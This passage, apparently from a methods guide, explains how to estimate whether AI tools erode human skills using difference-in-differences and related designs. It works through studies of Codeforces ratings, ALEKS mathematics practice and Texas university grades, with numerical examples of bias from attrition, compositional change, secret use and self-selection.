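The firm should also count people under the office that first offered them a job, ideally in an offer made before anyone knew where the assistant would go. Otherwise, keen AI users who move to the heavy-use offices may change the comparison.

### Who leaves and who stays

Duflo's survey covered men regardless of what they had done since leaving school, but a firm can usually test only its current employees, and an AI tool may change who stays. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared support agents who had an AI assistant with equally experienced agents who did not. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, against a baseline of 25 per cent.

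Suppose that, out of 100 novices, 25 would normally leave, and the 75 who stayed would average 70 on a test without AI. With the assistant, only 15 leave. If the 10 extra people who stay average 50, the new average is (75 × 70 + 10 × 50) ÷ 85 = 67.6. The average falls by 2.4 points because the firm kept 10 weaker novices who would otherwise have left.

This may not have happened at the firm Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Attrition fell among agents of all skill levels, without a clear pattern, so the additional agents who stayed may have been no weaker than the others. The researchers also warn that managers may have been more likely to give the assistant to agents they expected to stay, which would exaggerate its effect on attrition. At a different firm, the bias could go the other way. If managers used an AI tool's records to find and dismiss slow staff, the average would rise and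 might hide a real loss of skill.

The most direct remedy is to follow the same people and compare each person with their own earlier score. The ten weak novices scored 50 both times, and the average change is zero. This method understates the loss when people leave because their skills are fading. If 4 of 20 agents lose 15 points each, the average loss is 3 points. If two of those four resign before the second test, the remaining 18 show an average loss of only 1.7 points.

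Researchers who cannot find the people who left can still calculate how much the departures might affect the result. A method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 trims the group that kept more of its people. In the example, 85 of 100 novices stayed in the group with the assistant and 75 of 100 in the group without it. This means 10 of the 85 stayed only because of the assistant, but researchers cannot tell which 10. Removing the 10 lowest scores gives an average of 70 and an estimated effect of zero. Removing 10 of the highest gives (65 × 70 + 10 × 50) ÷ 75 = 67.3 and an estimated effect of −2.7. The effect on people who would have stayed either way lies between these two estimates, assuming that the groups were alike at the start and that the assistant never caused anyone to leave who would otherwise have stayed. When many more people leave one group than the other, the range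 can be too wide to be useful.

### Estimators that allow the group to change

Researchers cannot follow the same people over time when each survey samples new ones. *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (Hong, 2013) used such surveys to study whether Napster, an early file-sharing service, had reduced spending on music. Hong treated internet users as the exposed group and other people as the comparison group. But the people online in 1996 were younger, richer and better educated than those who joined later. The later users would probably have spent less on music even without Napster, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute some of that difference to it. Hong therefore matched households on their estimated chances of being internet users and of appearing in the earlier or later survey. He concluded that file sharing probably explained about 20 per cent of the fall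 in sales.

Surveys of AI users have the same weakness. Someone who used a chatbot every week in early 2023 was probably more interested in technology than a typical weekly user today. If each survey gives AI users a reasoning test, the average score may fall simply because AI has become more popular.

Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, give a more general solution. Methods for repeated samples usually assume that researchers draw from the same population at both dates. Sant'Anna and Xu drop this assumption, and assume parallel trends only among people with the same recorded traits. Their target is the people who are in the exposed group after the tool arrives. In a simplified notation, the effect is the average, over those people, of:

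Y − [A₁(x) + C₂(x) − C₁(x)]

Y is a person's actual score, and x is their recorded traits. A₁(x) is the average earlier score for people in the exposed group with those traits, and C₁(x) and C₂(x) are the average earlier and later scores for people in the comparison group with the same traits.

Suppose that in 2025 the accounting firm's graduate recruits at the adopting office average 77 instead of 80, and its other recruits average 47 instead of 50. At the comparison office, both groups score 1 point less than before, and the mix of recruits has not changed. Without the tool, the adopting office's predicted scores are therefore 80 − 1 = 79 for graduates and 50 − 1 = 49 for the others. Both groups score 2 points below the prediction, so the estimated effect is −2. The ordinary calculation would give −8, because the adopting office's average fell from 68 to 59 while the comparison office's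 fell by 1. The extra 6 points come from a change in who the adopting office hired.

Sant'Anna and Xu combine such predictions with weights that make the other groups resemble the later exposed group, so a rough model for the predictions can cause less error if the model for the weights is good, and vice versa. The method needs people of every type in both groups at both dates. If the firm hired no self-taught accountants before 2023, researchers have no earlier scores from which to predict theirs. The method is also less precise than the usual approach, because researchers cannot pool information about traits across the two dates.

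They also propose a test that compares this estimate with one that assumes the mix of people stays the same. A large difference suggests that changes in the mix matter. They tried the test on a study of how a tariff cut between South Africa and Mozambique affected corruption, and found no clear sign of a problem. A small difference can't rule out changes in traits that nobody recorded, such as how much recruits enjoy the work.

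### What the Codeforces study can show

Yao's study of 10,419 Codeforces users raises all these problems. Yao sorts users into entry cohorts by the date of their first rated contest. The cohorts contain 3,347 users who entered from 2015 to 2018, 5,293 who entered from 2019 until just before the preview release of GitHub Copilot on 29 June 2021, and 1,779 who entered from that date to 2024. Only the last cohort had a coding assistant available throughout their time in rated contests.

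After ChatGPT's release, users' practice changed most in the newest cohort, where the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more than in the oldest cohort. AI use would explain this, but so would novices ordinarily becoming experienced competitors, and Yao doesn't treat it as an effect of AI. The middle cohort's habits were already diverging from the oldest cohort's before ChatGPT, and neither later cohort changed abruptly when ChatGPT or Copilot came out. When Yao compared people at the same career stage, the newest cohort solved problems at the first attempt as often as the middle one, whose members had started before either tool came out. The difference from the oldest cohort was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most.

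The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Many people in the middle cohort joined during it, and Yao notes that the cohorts may have responded to it differently.

The evidence about skill comes from contest ratings. Yao compares users' average ratings before and after ChatGPT's release to test whether those with a stronger AI-like practice style gained less. Among 5,283 users on neither of the elite contest rosters, those with a style one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 points less, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among 1,407 users on the rosters, the gain was about 4 points smaller, with a margin of error from 16 points smaller to 9 points larger. That range is too wide to show that practice style makes no difference to elite programmers.

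Among the users on neither roster, the shortfall was about 6 points in the oldest cohort, 16 in the middle one and 34 in the newest. We would expect this if AI were slowing people's learning. But newcomers' ratings can also change more. The median rating in the oldest cohort was 1,874 both before and after ChatGPT, but in the newest it rose from 1,348 to 1,674. Any habit of slower learners, whether or not it involves AI, could therefore make more difference among newcomers.

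People also dropped out of the comparison. Yao could measure a user's style only if they had practised enough after ChatGPT's release, which left 6,690 of the 10,419 users. Users on the rosters were more likely to drop out (43 per cent) than the others (34 per cent), probably because many practise less once their contest is over. When Yao loosened the requirement to include more people, the roster users with a more AI-like style also gained clearly less. Lee's trimming method gives a range of less than 1 point to 18 points for the difference between the two groups, which was about 15 points in the main analysis.

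Among users on neither roster, Yao also included only those whose rating had reached 1,400 at some point. Someone who relied on AI from the start and never improved enough to reach 1,400 is missing from the data, which could make the harm look smaller than it is.

The positive result for elite contestants rests on even fewer people, the 67 newest-cohort users who reached the collegiate finals. Among them, a shift towards the AI-like style that was one standard deviation larger was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. Yao excluded more than half of the contestants since 2023 because they had practised too little, and the result weakened when Yao relaxed that rule. Yao acknowledges that university coaching, as well as screening by the qualifying rounds, could explain why practice style matters less among contestants.

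The study found that one way of practising was associated with slower progress. It had no group known not to have used AI, and users chose their own practice style. Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, so even if the association were causal, we would learn little from it about deskilling in the strict sense.

The study also could not detect a decline that all programmers shared, because a Codeforces rating depends on how people finish relative to their opponents. If every user became slower at finding faults to the same degree, they would finish in the same order and nobody's rating would change. If only half the users became worse, by the equivalent of 20 points, and the website kept the average rating steady, their ratings would fall by about 10 and the others' would rise by about 10. The difference between the halves would still be 20 points, but the others would seem to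 have improved when they had not.

Scores in the collegiate finals are absolute counts of problems solved. But the problems change each year, so Yao adjusts for differences between years to avoid mistaking a hard set for a weak group of contestants. The adjustment also removes any general decline in skill, because contestants solve fewer problems whether they have all become worse or the problems have become harder. To tell these apart, organisers would have to keep some problems secret and give them again in later years, under supervision, to people chosen in the same way.

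## Finding a comparison group when a tool reaches everyone at once

A decline that everyone shares is especially hard to measure when the tool also reaches everyone. People could use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospital or office to adopt it. According to a report from The Economist carried in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026), a 2025 survey by the education company Chegg found that 80 per cent of undergraduates in rich countries used AI in their studies, and newer polls put the figure in Britain at 94 per cent. The other 6 per cent of British undergraduates would make a poor comparison group because their choice is unusual, some of them may use AI without admitting it, and their lecturers may have changed the course because other students use AI.

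### Comparing tasks instead of people

Researchers can instead compare tasks that the tool does easily with tasks that it does badly or not at all, which economists call an exposure design. Suppose a college gives its new students a supervised mathematics test every autumn. When these students practise at home, they can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer, but they have to draw graphs themselves on the homework website. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of word problems answered correctly on the test falls from 80 to 72 per cent, and the share of graph problems falls from 70 to 68 per cent. Subtracting the change for graph problems from the change for word problems gives an estimated effect of −8 − (−2) = −6 percentage points.

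The parallel trends assumption is now that, without chatbots, scores on word problems and graph problems would have changed by the same amount. This is plausible if other changes affect mathematics in general, as a weaker intake or a new testing website would. Because the same students answer both kinds of question, their general ability also largely cancels out. The assumption is less plausible if something else affects one kind of question more. For example, if teenagers were reading less, they would find word problems harder but might draw graphs as well as ever.

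The design also assumes that the tool does not affect scores on graph problems. If chatbots caused the 2-point fall on graph problems, their true effect on word problems was −8 points, and the −6 estimate is only the difference between the two effects.

### What happened to study time in ALEKS

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student, and four employees of the publisher McGraw Hill, uses an exposure design. It studies ALEKS, a mathematics website that McGraw Hill owns and more than four million students use each year. One of the researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen questions into word problems, graph problems and others. An AI model sorted 86 per cent of them the same way, so the researchers used it to sort the remaining questions and dropped those that were neither word nor graph problems. Sorting mistakes should make the measured effect smaller, provided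 they are unrelated to how students' results changed after 2022.

For study time, the researchers had 3.2 million records of students working on a topic, from 2015 to 2025. They fitted this regression separately for each age group:

Yⱼq = δⱼ + τq + β × (Wordⱼ × Quartersq) + uⱼq

Yⱼq is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q. Because it uses logarithms, the two kinds of problem have to follow parallel trends in percentage terms. The topic effect δⱼ, the quarter effect τq and the remainder uⱼq work as in the accountants' regression. Wordⱼ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. Quartersq is 0 before ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 every quarter, so β is the extra change per quarter on word problems.

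For college students β was −0.0284, or about 2.8 per cent less time each quarter. Over eleven quarters this compounds to exp(11 × −0.0284) − 1, a fall of about 27 per cent (the researchers give 26.9). For high-school students the fall was 31.3 per cent. Both figures are for the end of the period, when the gap was widest. When the researchers fitted a single drop instead of a gradual one, which roughly gives the average over the whole period, they found falls of 10.0 and 13.9 per cent respectively.

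Middle-school students spent 9.0 per cent less time on word problems by the end, while fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, showed no detectable change. The researchers expected this pattern because older students do more work alone and have freer access to chatbots. The lack of change among fifth-graders also makes it less likely that something in the website made word problems quicker. But the age pattern concerns only study time. The evidence on skill comes from students entering college, so it can't show whether younger students who kept their study habits also kept their skills.

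Before ChatGPT, college students' time on word problems was rising by about 0.7 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems, and high-school students' time by about 0.5 per cent, so the trends were not exactly parallel. If that drift had continued, the true falls would be larger than the main estimates, which the researchers therefore call conservative. Adjusting for the drift gives falls of 35.8 and 37.0 per cent. But the researchers note that the earlier movement looks partly cyclical. At 0.7 per cent a quarter, the drift would have added roughly 20 per cent to the relative time on word problems over the seven years before ChatGPT, so a swing back could explain part of the later fall. Economists have formal ways to bound such errors, but the researchers rest their main causal claims on supervised tests, where they found no earlier drift.

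### Supervised and unsupervised tests

Students who spend less time on word problems may have become more efficient, perhaps by getting better explanations from a chatbot. The researchers tested this with a placement test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Students usually take it first without supervision, practise on the website, and then take it again. George Washington University's *ALEKS Math Placement Test*, for example, describes two unsupervised practice attempts, each followed by study, and then a supervised test that counts.

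The test normally chooses questions based on each student's earlier answers. Weaker students get easier questions, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of skill. The researchers therefore used only the one question in every 30 that the system assigns without regard to earlier answers. That left 6,698 supervised answers on 66 topics, from mid-2020 to the end of 2025, and 3,223 unsupervised ones. For response times, they had 12.2 million records.

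| Change on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Unsupervised test | Supervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per question | −11.6% | 0.0% |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

The supervised column measures unassisted performance, and the unsupervised column probably measures a mix of assisted and unassisted performance. If students had become more efficient at word problems, they should also have become faster under supervision. They did not, and they were less likely to answer correctly.

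The supervised result is much less certain than the study-time result. The odds after eleven quarters were 0.75 times what they would otherwise have been, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost no loss. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" 1,000 times, 5.6 per cent of the shuffles gave an estimate at least as large as the real one, compared with 2.7 per cent when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. Fitting a single drop instead of a gradual one gives odds 0.82 times as high, with an interval of about 0.66 to 1.01. The evidence for a loss therefore depends partly on assuming that the effect grew steadily.

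### Converting odds into correct answers

Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A student who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.75 gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent correct. So a 25 per cent fall in the odds lowers the score of a group that starts at 80 per cent by 5 percentage points. The interval for that group runs from a fall of about 11 points to one of less than half a point. A group that starts at 50 per cent would drop by about 7 points, to 43 per cent.

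Press coverage has made the loss look larger. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the share of word problems students answered correctly on supervised tests fell from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent, and describes this as a roughly 25 per cent reduction in the odds. But that fall would cut the odds of a correct answer from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of more than 60 per cent, which is far outside the researchers' interval. The mistake may come from applying the 25 per cent reduction to the percentage of correct answers instead of the odds, since 60 is 25 per cent less than 80.

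The researchers also charted the share of correct answers each year. Supervised results on word problems decline after 2022, while those on graph problems stay roughly flat. The 60 per cent may come from this chart, which gives every question equal weight, however few students answered it, and leaves out the adjustments in the regression. The 25 per cent estimate corresponds to 75 per cent correct, but the two figures are different quantities, so both may be right.

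### Why the opposite results do not settle the cause

The researchers argue that only AI use could explain why students did worse on supervised word problems and better on unsupervised ones. This pattern is strong evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI use during practice caused the supervised decline. Students' reading could have worsened for other reasons, lowering their supervised scores, while chatbots still raised their unsupervised scores.

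The researchers could help separate these explanations by linking each student's behaviour in practice to the same student's supervised test, to see whether the students who rushed through word problems at home are the ones who later failed them. At present the study-time data and the test data come from different groups of students. The researchers could also add word problems that chatbots solve badly. If reading were the cause, students should become worse at those too.

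The timing is also less informative than for study time. The supervised answers begin in the third quarter of 2020, so all those from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic and its aftermath. The researchers found no sign that the two kinds of question were diverging in those years, but with so few answers, a modest divergence would be hard to detect.

Even if AI caused the decline, the study can't show whether students lost a skill or never acquired it, because different students enter college each year.

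### Losses that both kinds of task share

The quarter effect τq removes any change shared by all questions, including any harm AI does to students' math skills overall. For example, students who get used to asking for help may give up sooner on every kind of question. The flat line for supervised graph problems is some evidence that this shared loss is small. But it is a simple before-and-after comparison, so recovery from the pandemic could have offset a loss.

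The estimate could also overstate the harm if students used the time they saved on word problems to practise graphs and improved at them. There is little sign of this in ALEKS, where time spent on graph problems stayed stable.

The researchers warn that graph problems are also becoming easier to hand over to AI, because some models can read images and operate a web browser. Once students can have an AI agent draw the graph, their graph skills may decline too, and the gap between the two kinds of question would shrink or stop growing. If the study continued to 2028, it might then find a smaller effect even though the total harm had grown.

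### Grades at a Texas university

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, applied the same design to grades and found a gain. The study covers 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, every autumn from 2018 to 2025, with just over 507,000 enrolments. Texas requires its public universities to post undergraduate syllabuses online. Chirikov had an AI model list the tasks in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus and measured exposure as the share of them that were writing or coding. The university had published those syllabuses in August, three months before ChatGPT came out. Some lecturers later changed their assignments in response to AI, so using later syllabuses might have made the most affected courses look unexposed.

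Chirikov found that the share of students receiving an A rose by 13 percentage points more in a course with an exposure of 1 than in one with an exposure of 0. In autumn 2022, the share receiving an A was 44 per cent. Most of the gain came from students who would otherwise have received an A-minus or a B-plus, and the share who failed or nearly failed did not clearly change.

The 13 points are the estimated extra rise in the share of A grades for a course made up entirely of writing and coding, which has an exposure of 1, compared with a course that has neither. The average exposure was 0.24, and three-quarters of courses were at 0.36 or lower. At 0.36, the share of A grades would have risen nearly 5 points more than in a course with no writing or coding. Across all the courses, the share rose from 44.0 to 47.8 per cent between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025, not by the 13 points that The Decoder's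 *AI is inflating student grades* reports.

Since a course grade mixes work done at home with work done in class, the result does not show that students became better at writing or coding. Chirikov divided the courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. The estimated gain in A grades was 1.7 points per unit of exposure in courses where homework counted for less, and 16 points larger in courses where it counted for more. We would expect this if AI were doing the homework, but not if it were teaching the students, because they would then do better in class too. The contrast resembles the one between ALEKS's unsupervised and supervised tests.

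This study comes closest to measuring unassisted performance in the courses with little homework, but those results can't show whether skills changed. The margin of error around the estimate of 1.7 points runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 11. Lecturers may also adjust their marking to keep the share of A grades steady, which would hide a decline in skills.

Chirikov also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which AI is less able to do for students, and found no significant effect. This placebo test is weak because the estimate was 6 points with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the 13 points for writing and coding.

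Other measures of exposure can pick up influences besides the tool. Chirikov criticises an Israeli study that compared courses graded almost entirely on take-home work with courses graded almost entirely on in-class exams. Students were returning to classrooms after the pandemic around the time ChatGPT came out, which may have affected the two kinds of course differently. Measuring exposure by the share of writing and coding tasks reduces this problem but does not remove it, because courses with a lot of writing are still mostly in different departments from courses with little.

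### Doses instead of groups

The Texas courses vary in their amount of exposure, which economists call the dose, whereas the Polish endoscopists either had the software or didn't. When there is no untreated comparison group, researchers can compare people who got a high dose with people who got a low one. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that this comparison needs a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends.

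Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff a chatbot for a year and tests them without AI before and after. Staff who never used it lose 1 point, those who used it two hours a week lose 3, and those who used it ten hours a week lose 9. If all three groups would have lost 1 point without the chatbot, ordinary parallel trends holds. The firm can then subtract that point and conclude that the chatbot lowered light users' scores by 2 points and heavy users' scores by 8.

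The firm might conclude that eight extra hours a week cost 6 points. But this comparison mixes two things:

Difference between heavy and light users = effect of the extra hours on heavy users + difference in how the two groups respond to light use

Suppose heavy users tend to paste whole files into the chatbot, while light users ask it to explain single entries. If heavy users had used it for only two hours, they might have lost 6 points, compared with the 2 that light users lost. The eight extra hours would then have lowered their scores by 8 − 6 = 2 points, and the other 4 points of the 6-point gap would come from a difference between the groups. If a firm limited everyone to two hours, hoping that heavy users would regain 6 points, they would regain only 2.

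To read the 6 points as the effect of extra hours, the firm must assume that heavy users would have changed as much as light users did if they had used the chatbot as little. Callaway and colleagues call this assumption strong parallel trends. They observe that researchers often state the ordinary assumption but interpret their results as if they had made the strong one.

If one group never used the tool, the firm can avoid the problem by comparing all users with that group. Callaway and colleagues did this with a 1983 reform of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, which ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs. The reform did not affect the roughly 15 per cent of hospitals that had no Medicare patients. Compared with these, the other hospitals increased their capital relative to labour by about 18 per cent, 1.5 times the comparable estimate from the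 usual regression, which fits one straight line through all the doses. The effect rose steeply at low doses and then levelled off or even fell slightly, so the slope of a single line would have been a poor guide both to the reform's total effect and to the effect of a little more exposure.

After a public chatbot release, there may be no group like those hospitals. Some of the Texas courses had no writing or coding, but students in a physics course can still ask a chatbot to solve their problem sets. Chirikov's estimate therefore compares more exposed courses with less exposed ones, and it needs something close to strong parallel trends. If the chatbot raised the share of A grades by 2 points in every course, the year effects would remove those 2 points. If lecturers in writing courses marked AI-assisted work more generously than other lecturers did, part of the 13 points would come from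 their marking.

### When non-users secretly use the tool

People in a comparison group can use the tool without the researchers knowing. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, some Italians may have reached it with tools that hide their location. Suppose a college compares a group in which every student uses a chatbot with a group in which nobody is supposed to, but 30 per cent do. If using the chatbot lowers each user's score by 10 points, the first group's average falls by 10 and the second's by 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the estimated loss is only 7.

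If the college knows about the 30 per cent, it can divide the measured loss of 7 points by the gap in use (1 − 0.3 = 0.7) to recover the true loss of 10. But this works only if the secret users lose as much as everyone else. In the table, users in the first group always lose 10 points, and only the effect on the secret users varies.

| Loss for each secret user | Average loss in the comparison group | Estimated loss | Estimated loss ÷ 0.7 |
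|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 points | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 points | 6 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 40 points | 12 | 2-point gain | 2.9-point gain |

The last two rows are plausible because the students who secretly use a forbidden tool may well be those who depend on it most. When these students lose 40 points each, the chatbot appears to improve skills.

*Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* also requires, for dividing by the gap in use, that the effect on people who were already using the tool at the start not change over time. This is hard to defend for skills, because someone may lose more after two years of using a chatbot than after one. The paper's conclusion recommends finding a comparison group in which the share of users stays constant, but after a public release, use tends to grow everywhere at once.

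Surveys are a poor way to find out who uses the tool. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and others, in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Suppose 60 of every 100 students use AI and half of them say they don't. The 70 who report not using it then include 30 users, or 43 per cent. If the true loss were 10 points, comparing reported users with reported non-users would show a loss of only 5.7, even if no non-users claimed to use AI.

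An exposure design avoids this problem because researchers need to know only which tasks the tool can do, not who used it. But they learn nothing about individual users.

### When the tool changes things for non-users

AI may affect even students who do not use it. Suppose a student shares a chatbot's answers with a friend who doesn't use one, and the friend copies them, practises less and loses some skill. This distorts the estimate just as secret use does, but a survey of chatbot use would miss it even if the friend answered truthfully.

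Teachers can also cause spillovers. *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble* (Gecker, 2025) reports that take-home tests and essays are becoming obsolete because so many students use AI. A student who has never used AI may therefore write essays in class, and may get better at writing without notes or worse at long research projects.

Lecturers who notice weaker answers may also set easier exams. Like any change in a test, this distorts the estimate only if it affects one group more than the other. When lecturers set their own exams, probably only the most exposed courses will get easier ones. If the easier exams add 4 points to each score, a comparison between courses will show a true loss of 10 points as a loss of 6.

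If every lecturer in a college cut the reading list because students no longer finished it, AI users and non-users might both learn less, and comparing them would not show that loss. To measure it, researchers would have to compare colleges where few people use AI with colleges where many do, and colleges with few users are now hard to find.

If researchers know which students started using AI and when, they can look for spillovers within a school, for example by checking whether non-users' scores fall as more of their classmates start using it. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students that could be used to examine this.

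### Access and use

Exposure designs, such as the comparison of the two accounting offices, estimate an average effect across people who used the tool and people who did not. If the 5-point drop on ALEKS word problems came entirely from the 40 per cent of students who had AI solve their practice problems, those students would have lost an average of 12.5 points. A college planning its remedial courses needs the average for all students, but a student deciding whether to use a chatbot for homework needs the estimate for users.

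Researchers can divide the effect of access by the share of users only if access makes no difference to people who don't use the tool. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomised trial in which this may not hold. They gave an AI tutor to some course sections at a large American public university, in a trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses the gap was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Students with access also participated less on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations.

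Some of that fall could be among students who never opened the tutor. If their classmates asked it questions instead of posting them on the course forum, everyone would have fewer answers to read there. Dividing the effect on grades by the share of students who used the tutor would then attribute the whole loss to the users' own habits, even though their classmates shared it. Students without access to the tutor could presumably still use public chatbots, so the trial measures the effect of adding a course tutor to whatever AI students already had, rather than the effect of AI compared with none.

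## Why parallel trends fails when people choose to use the tool

Liu, Sweet and colleagues assigned their AI tutor at random, but most people who use AI decided for themselves whether and when to start. Researchers who compare these users with non-users need to know why the users started when they did. Some reasons don't bias a difference-in-differences estimate, but others can make a loss of skill look like a gain.

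### Steady levels and passing shocks

Suppose the accounting firm leaves the choice to its junior accountants. They take the usual unassisted test in December, and in January each decides whether to subscribe to a chatbot. Without the chatbot, a person's score would be the sum of three parts, the same ones as in the regression with fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ

As before, αᵢ is the person's steady level and φₜ is the period effect. The passing shock εᵢₜ is whatever makes this person's score unusually high or low that year, such as a new baby, a cold on test day or a lucky run of questions.

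Between the two tests, a person's score without the chatbot changes by (φ₂ − φ₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁). The steady level drops out, so the estimate is not biased if stronger or weaker accountants are more likely to subscribe. Suppose, as in the two-office example, that the subscribers' steady level is 70, the others' is 64, the second test is 1 point harder and the chatbot lowers scores by 3 points. The estimate is then −3, which is correct.

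Now suppose the subscribers sign up because they have had a bad autumn. Their steady level is still 70, but they score 65 on the first test. If the bad spell is over by the next test, they would score 69 without the chatbot and 66 with it. Their average rises by 1 point while the others' falls by 1, so the estimated effect is +2, even though the chatbot lowered their scores by 3 points.

### How large the bias is

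Bad spells often last longer than that. Let r be the share of a shock that remains, on average, at the next test. Let g be the adopters' average shock at the first test minus the other people's. If new shocks in the second year are unrelated to who adopted, the gap that remains without the tool is r × g. The bias is the change in the gap:

Bias = r × g − g = (r − 1) × g

For adopters who are 5 points below their norm, compared with others who are at theirs, g is −5.

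| Share of the bad spell that lasts (r) | Adopters' first score | Second score without the chatbot | Second score with it | Bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 69 | 66 | +5 | +2 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 66 | 63 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 0 | −3 |

The true effect is −3 in every row. The estimate has the wrong sign whenever less than 40 per cent of the bad spell lasts. If all of it lasts, the bias disappears because the shock is in effect a new steady level. For people who adopt after an unusually good year, the bias is negative. With g = +5 and r = 0.6 it is −2, so the estimate is −5 instead of −3.

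Non-subscribers' shocks also affect the bias. If a fifth of the staff subscribe and shocks average zero across the firm, non-subscribers must average 1.25 points above their norm. The gap between the two groups' average shocks is then −6.25 points, and the bias with r = 0 is +6.25 points.

A short test makes the problem worse, because luck makes up more of each score and does not carry over to the next test. A longer follow-up also makes it worse. If 60 per cent of a bad spell remains after one year, 36 per cent remains after two and about 22 per cent after three. The bias grows from +2 to +3.2 and then +3.9, so a researcher who follows the subscribers for three years would see an apparent benefit that grows with use.

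### The dip before job training

The drop in trainees' earnings that Ashenfelter reported in 1978 is an example of this pattern. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023) quote his explanation in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* that the Department of Labor had instructions to enrol unemployed workers, who were also the people most likely to want training. Economists now call the pattern "Ashenfelter's dip", and Smith notes in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* that it has since appeared among participants in many other programmes.

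The example of the accountants shows why Ashenfelter's estimates varied so much with the months he called "before". Suppose the subscribers scored at their norm in December 2024, fell 5 points below it in December 2025 and then subscribed. By December 2026, 60 per cent of the dip remains, so without the chatbot they would be 3 points below their norm. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone, that is a rise of 2 points since 2025 and a fall of 3 since 2024. If the chatbot actually lowers their scores by 3 points, the estimated effect is therefore −1 with the 2025 test as the baseline and −6 with the 2024 test. Using a baseline from before the dip removes the bias only if the dip is over by the final test.

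A student may likewise start using a chatbot after a poor mark. The study of Chinese secondary students may have this problem, because they started using AI at different times.

### Improvers, overloaded staff and struggling teams

When people adopt the tool for other reasons, the bias in the estimate differs in size and direction. In the examples below, the tool lowers each adopter's score by 3 points, and non-adopters' scores stay level.

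| Adopters | Change without the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily stronger or weaker than the others | 0 | −3 |
| Recovering from a bad year | +5 | +2 |
| Improving quickly | +4 | +1 |
| About to be overloaded or lose interest | −4 | −7 |

Keen learners are often the first to try a new tool. Suppose they would have improved by 4 points a year without it, while others stayed level. If the tool lowered their skill by 3 points, the estimate would show a 1-point gain after one year. Because their underlying growth accumulates, the same 3-point loss would appear as a 5-point gain after two years. This bias doesn't depend on temporary shocks, and it can occur even when an adopter's first score is normal for that person.

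An overloaded accountant may also have a normal first score. Suppose she learns in December that her caseload will double and subscribes to the chatbot to cope. Even without the chatbot, she would have lost 4 points because the extra work left her no time to keep up her skills, but researchers would attribute all 7 points of her decline to it. The same problem arises when a student who has already decided to drop mathematics hands the remaining homework to a chatbot, because losing interest caused both the chatbot use and much of the decline.

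Managers often give a new tool to a struggling team, and the bias depends on why the team is struggling. If the team has always been weak by about the same margin, there is no bias. If it had one bad quarter and would have recovered by 5 points anyway, the tool looks better than it is. If its scores are falling by 2 points a year because its best people are leaving, the tool looks worse than it is, and after one year a true loss of 3 points is estimated as a loss of 5. A researcher who knows only that the firm started with struggling teams cannot tell the direction of the bias.

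People may also adopt the tool because they expect to gain from it, which does not by itself break parallel trends. Suppose the chatbot would raise half the accountants' scores by 4 points and lower the other half's by 8, and only the first half subscribe. If both halves' scores would have changed equally without the chatbot, the estimate of +4 is correct for the subscribers.

Parallel trends can fail when the gain people expect from the tool depends on how their coming year will go. People usually subscribe to a chatbot to save time rather than to improve their unassisted test scores, and those whose workload is about to rise, like the overloaded accountants in the table, have the most time to save. Choosing the tool for gains in assisted work can therefore bias an estimate of unassisted skill even if nobody thinks about the test.

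### What people know when they choose

Researchers seldom know the exact rule by which people decide whether to use the tool, but they may know what information people consider. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Ghanem and colleagues' main theorem is that parallel trends holds for every possible rule based on all of this information if and only if the information does not predict how people's scores would have changed without the tool.

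| What people base the choice on | What must be true of their scores without the tool |
|---|---|
| Fixed traits only | At each level of those traits, shocks have the same average at both tests |
| Everything up to the first test, including that year's shock | On average, a good or bad year lasts in full (r = 1) |
| Only their first score | On average, someone 5 points below the mean now would be 5 points below it next time |
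| The gains and costs they will have in the second year | People with large and small gains would have changed equally on average |
| Earlier events unrelated to the first score | People who did and did not have those events would have changed equally on average |

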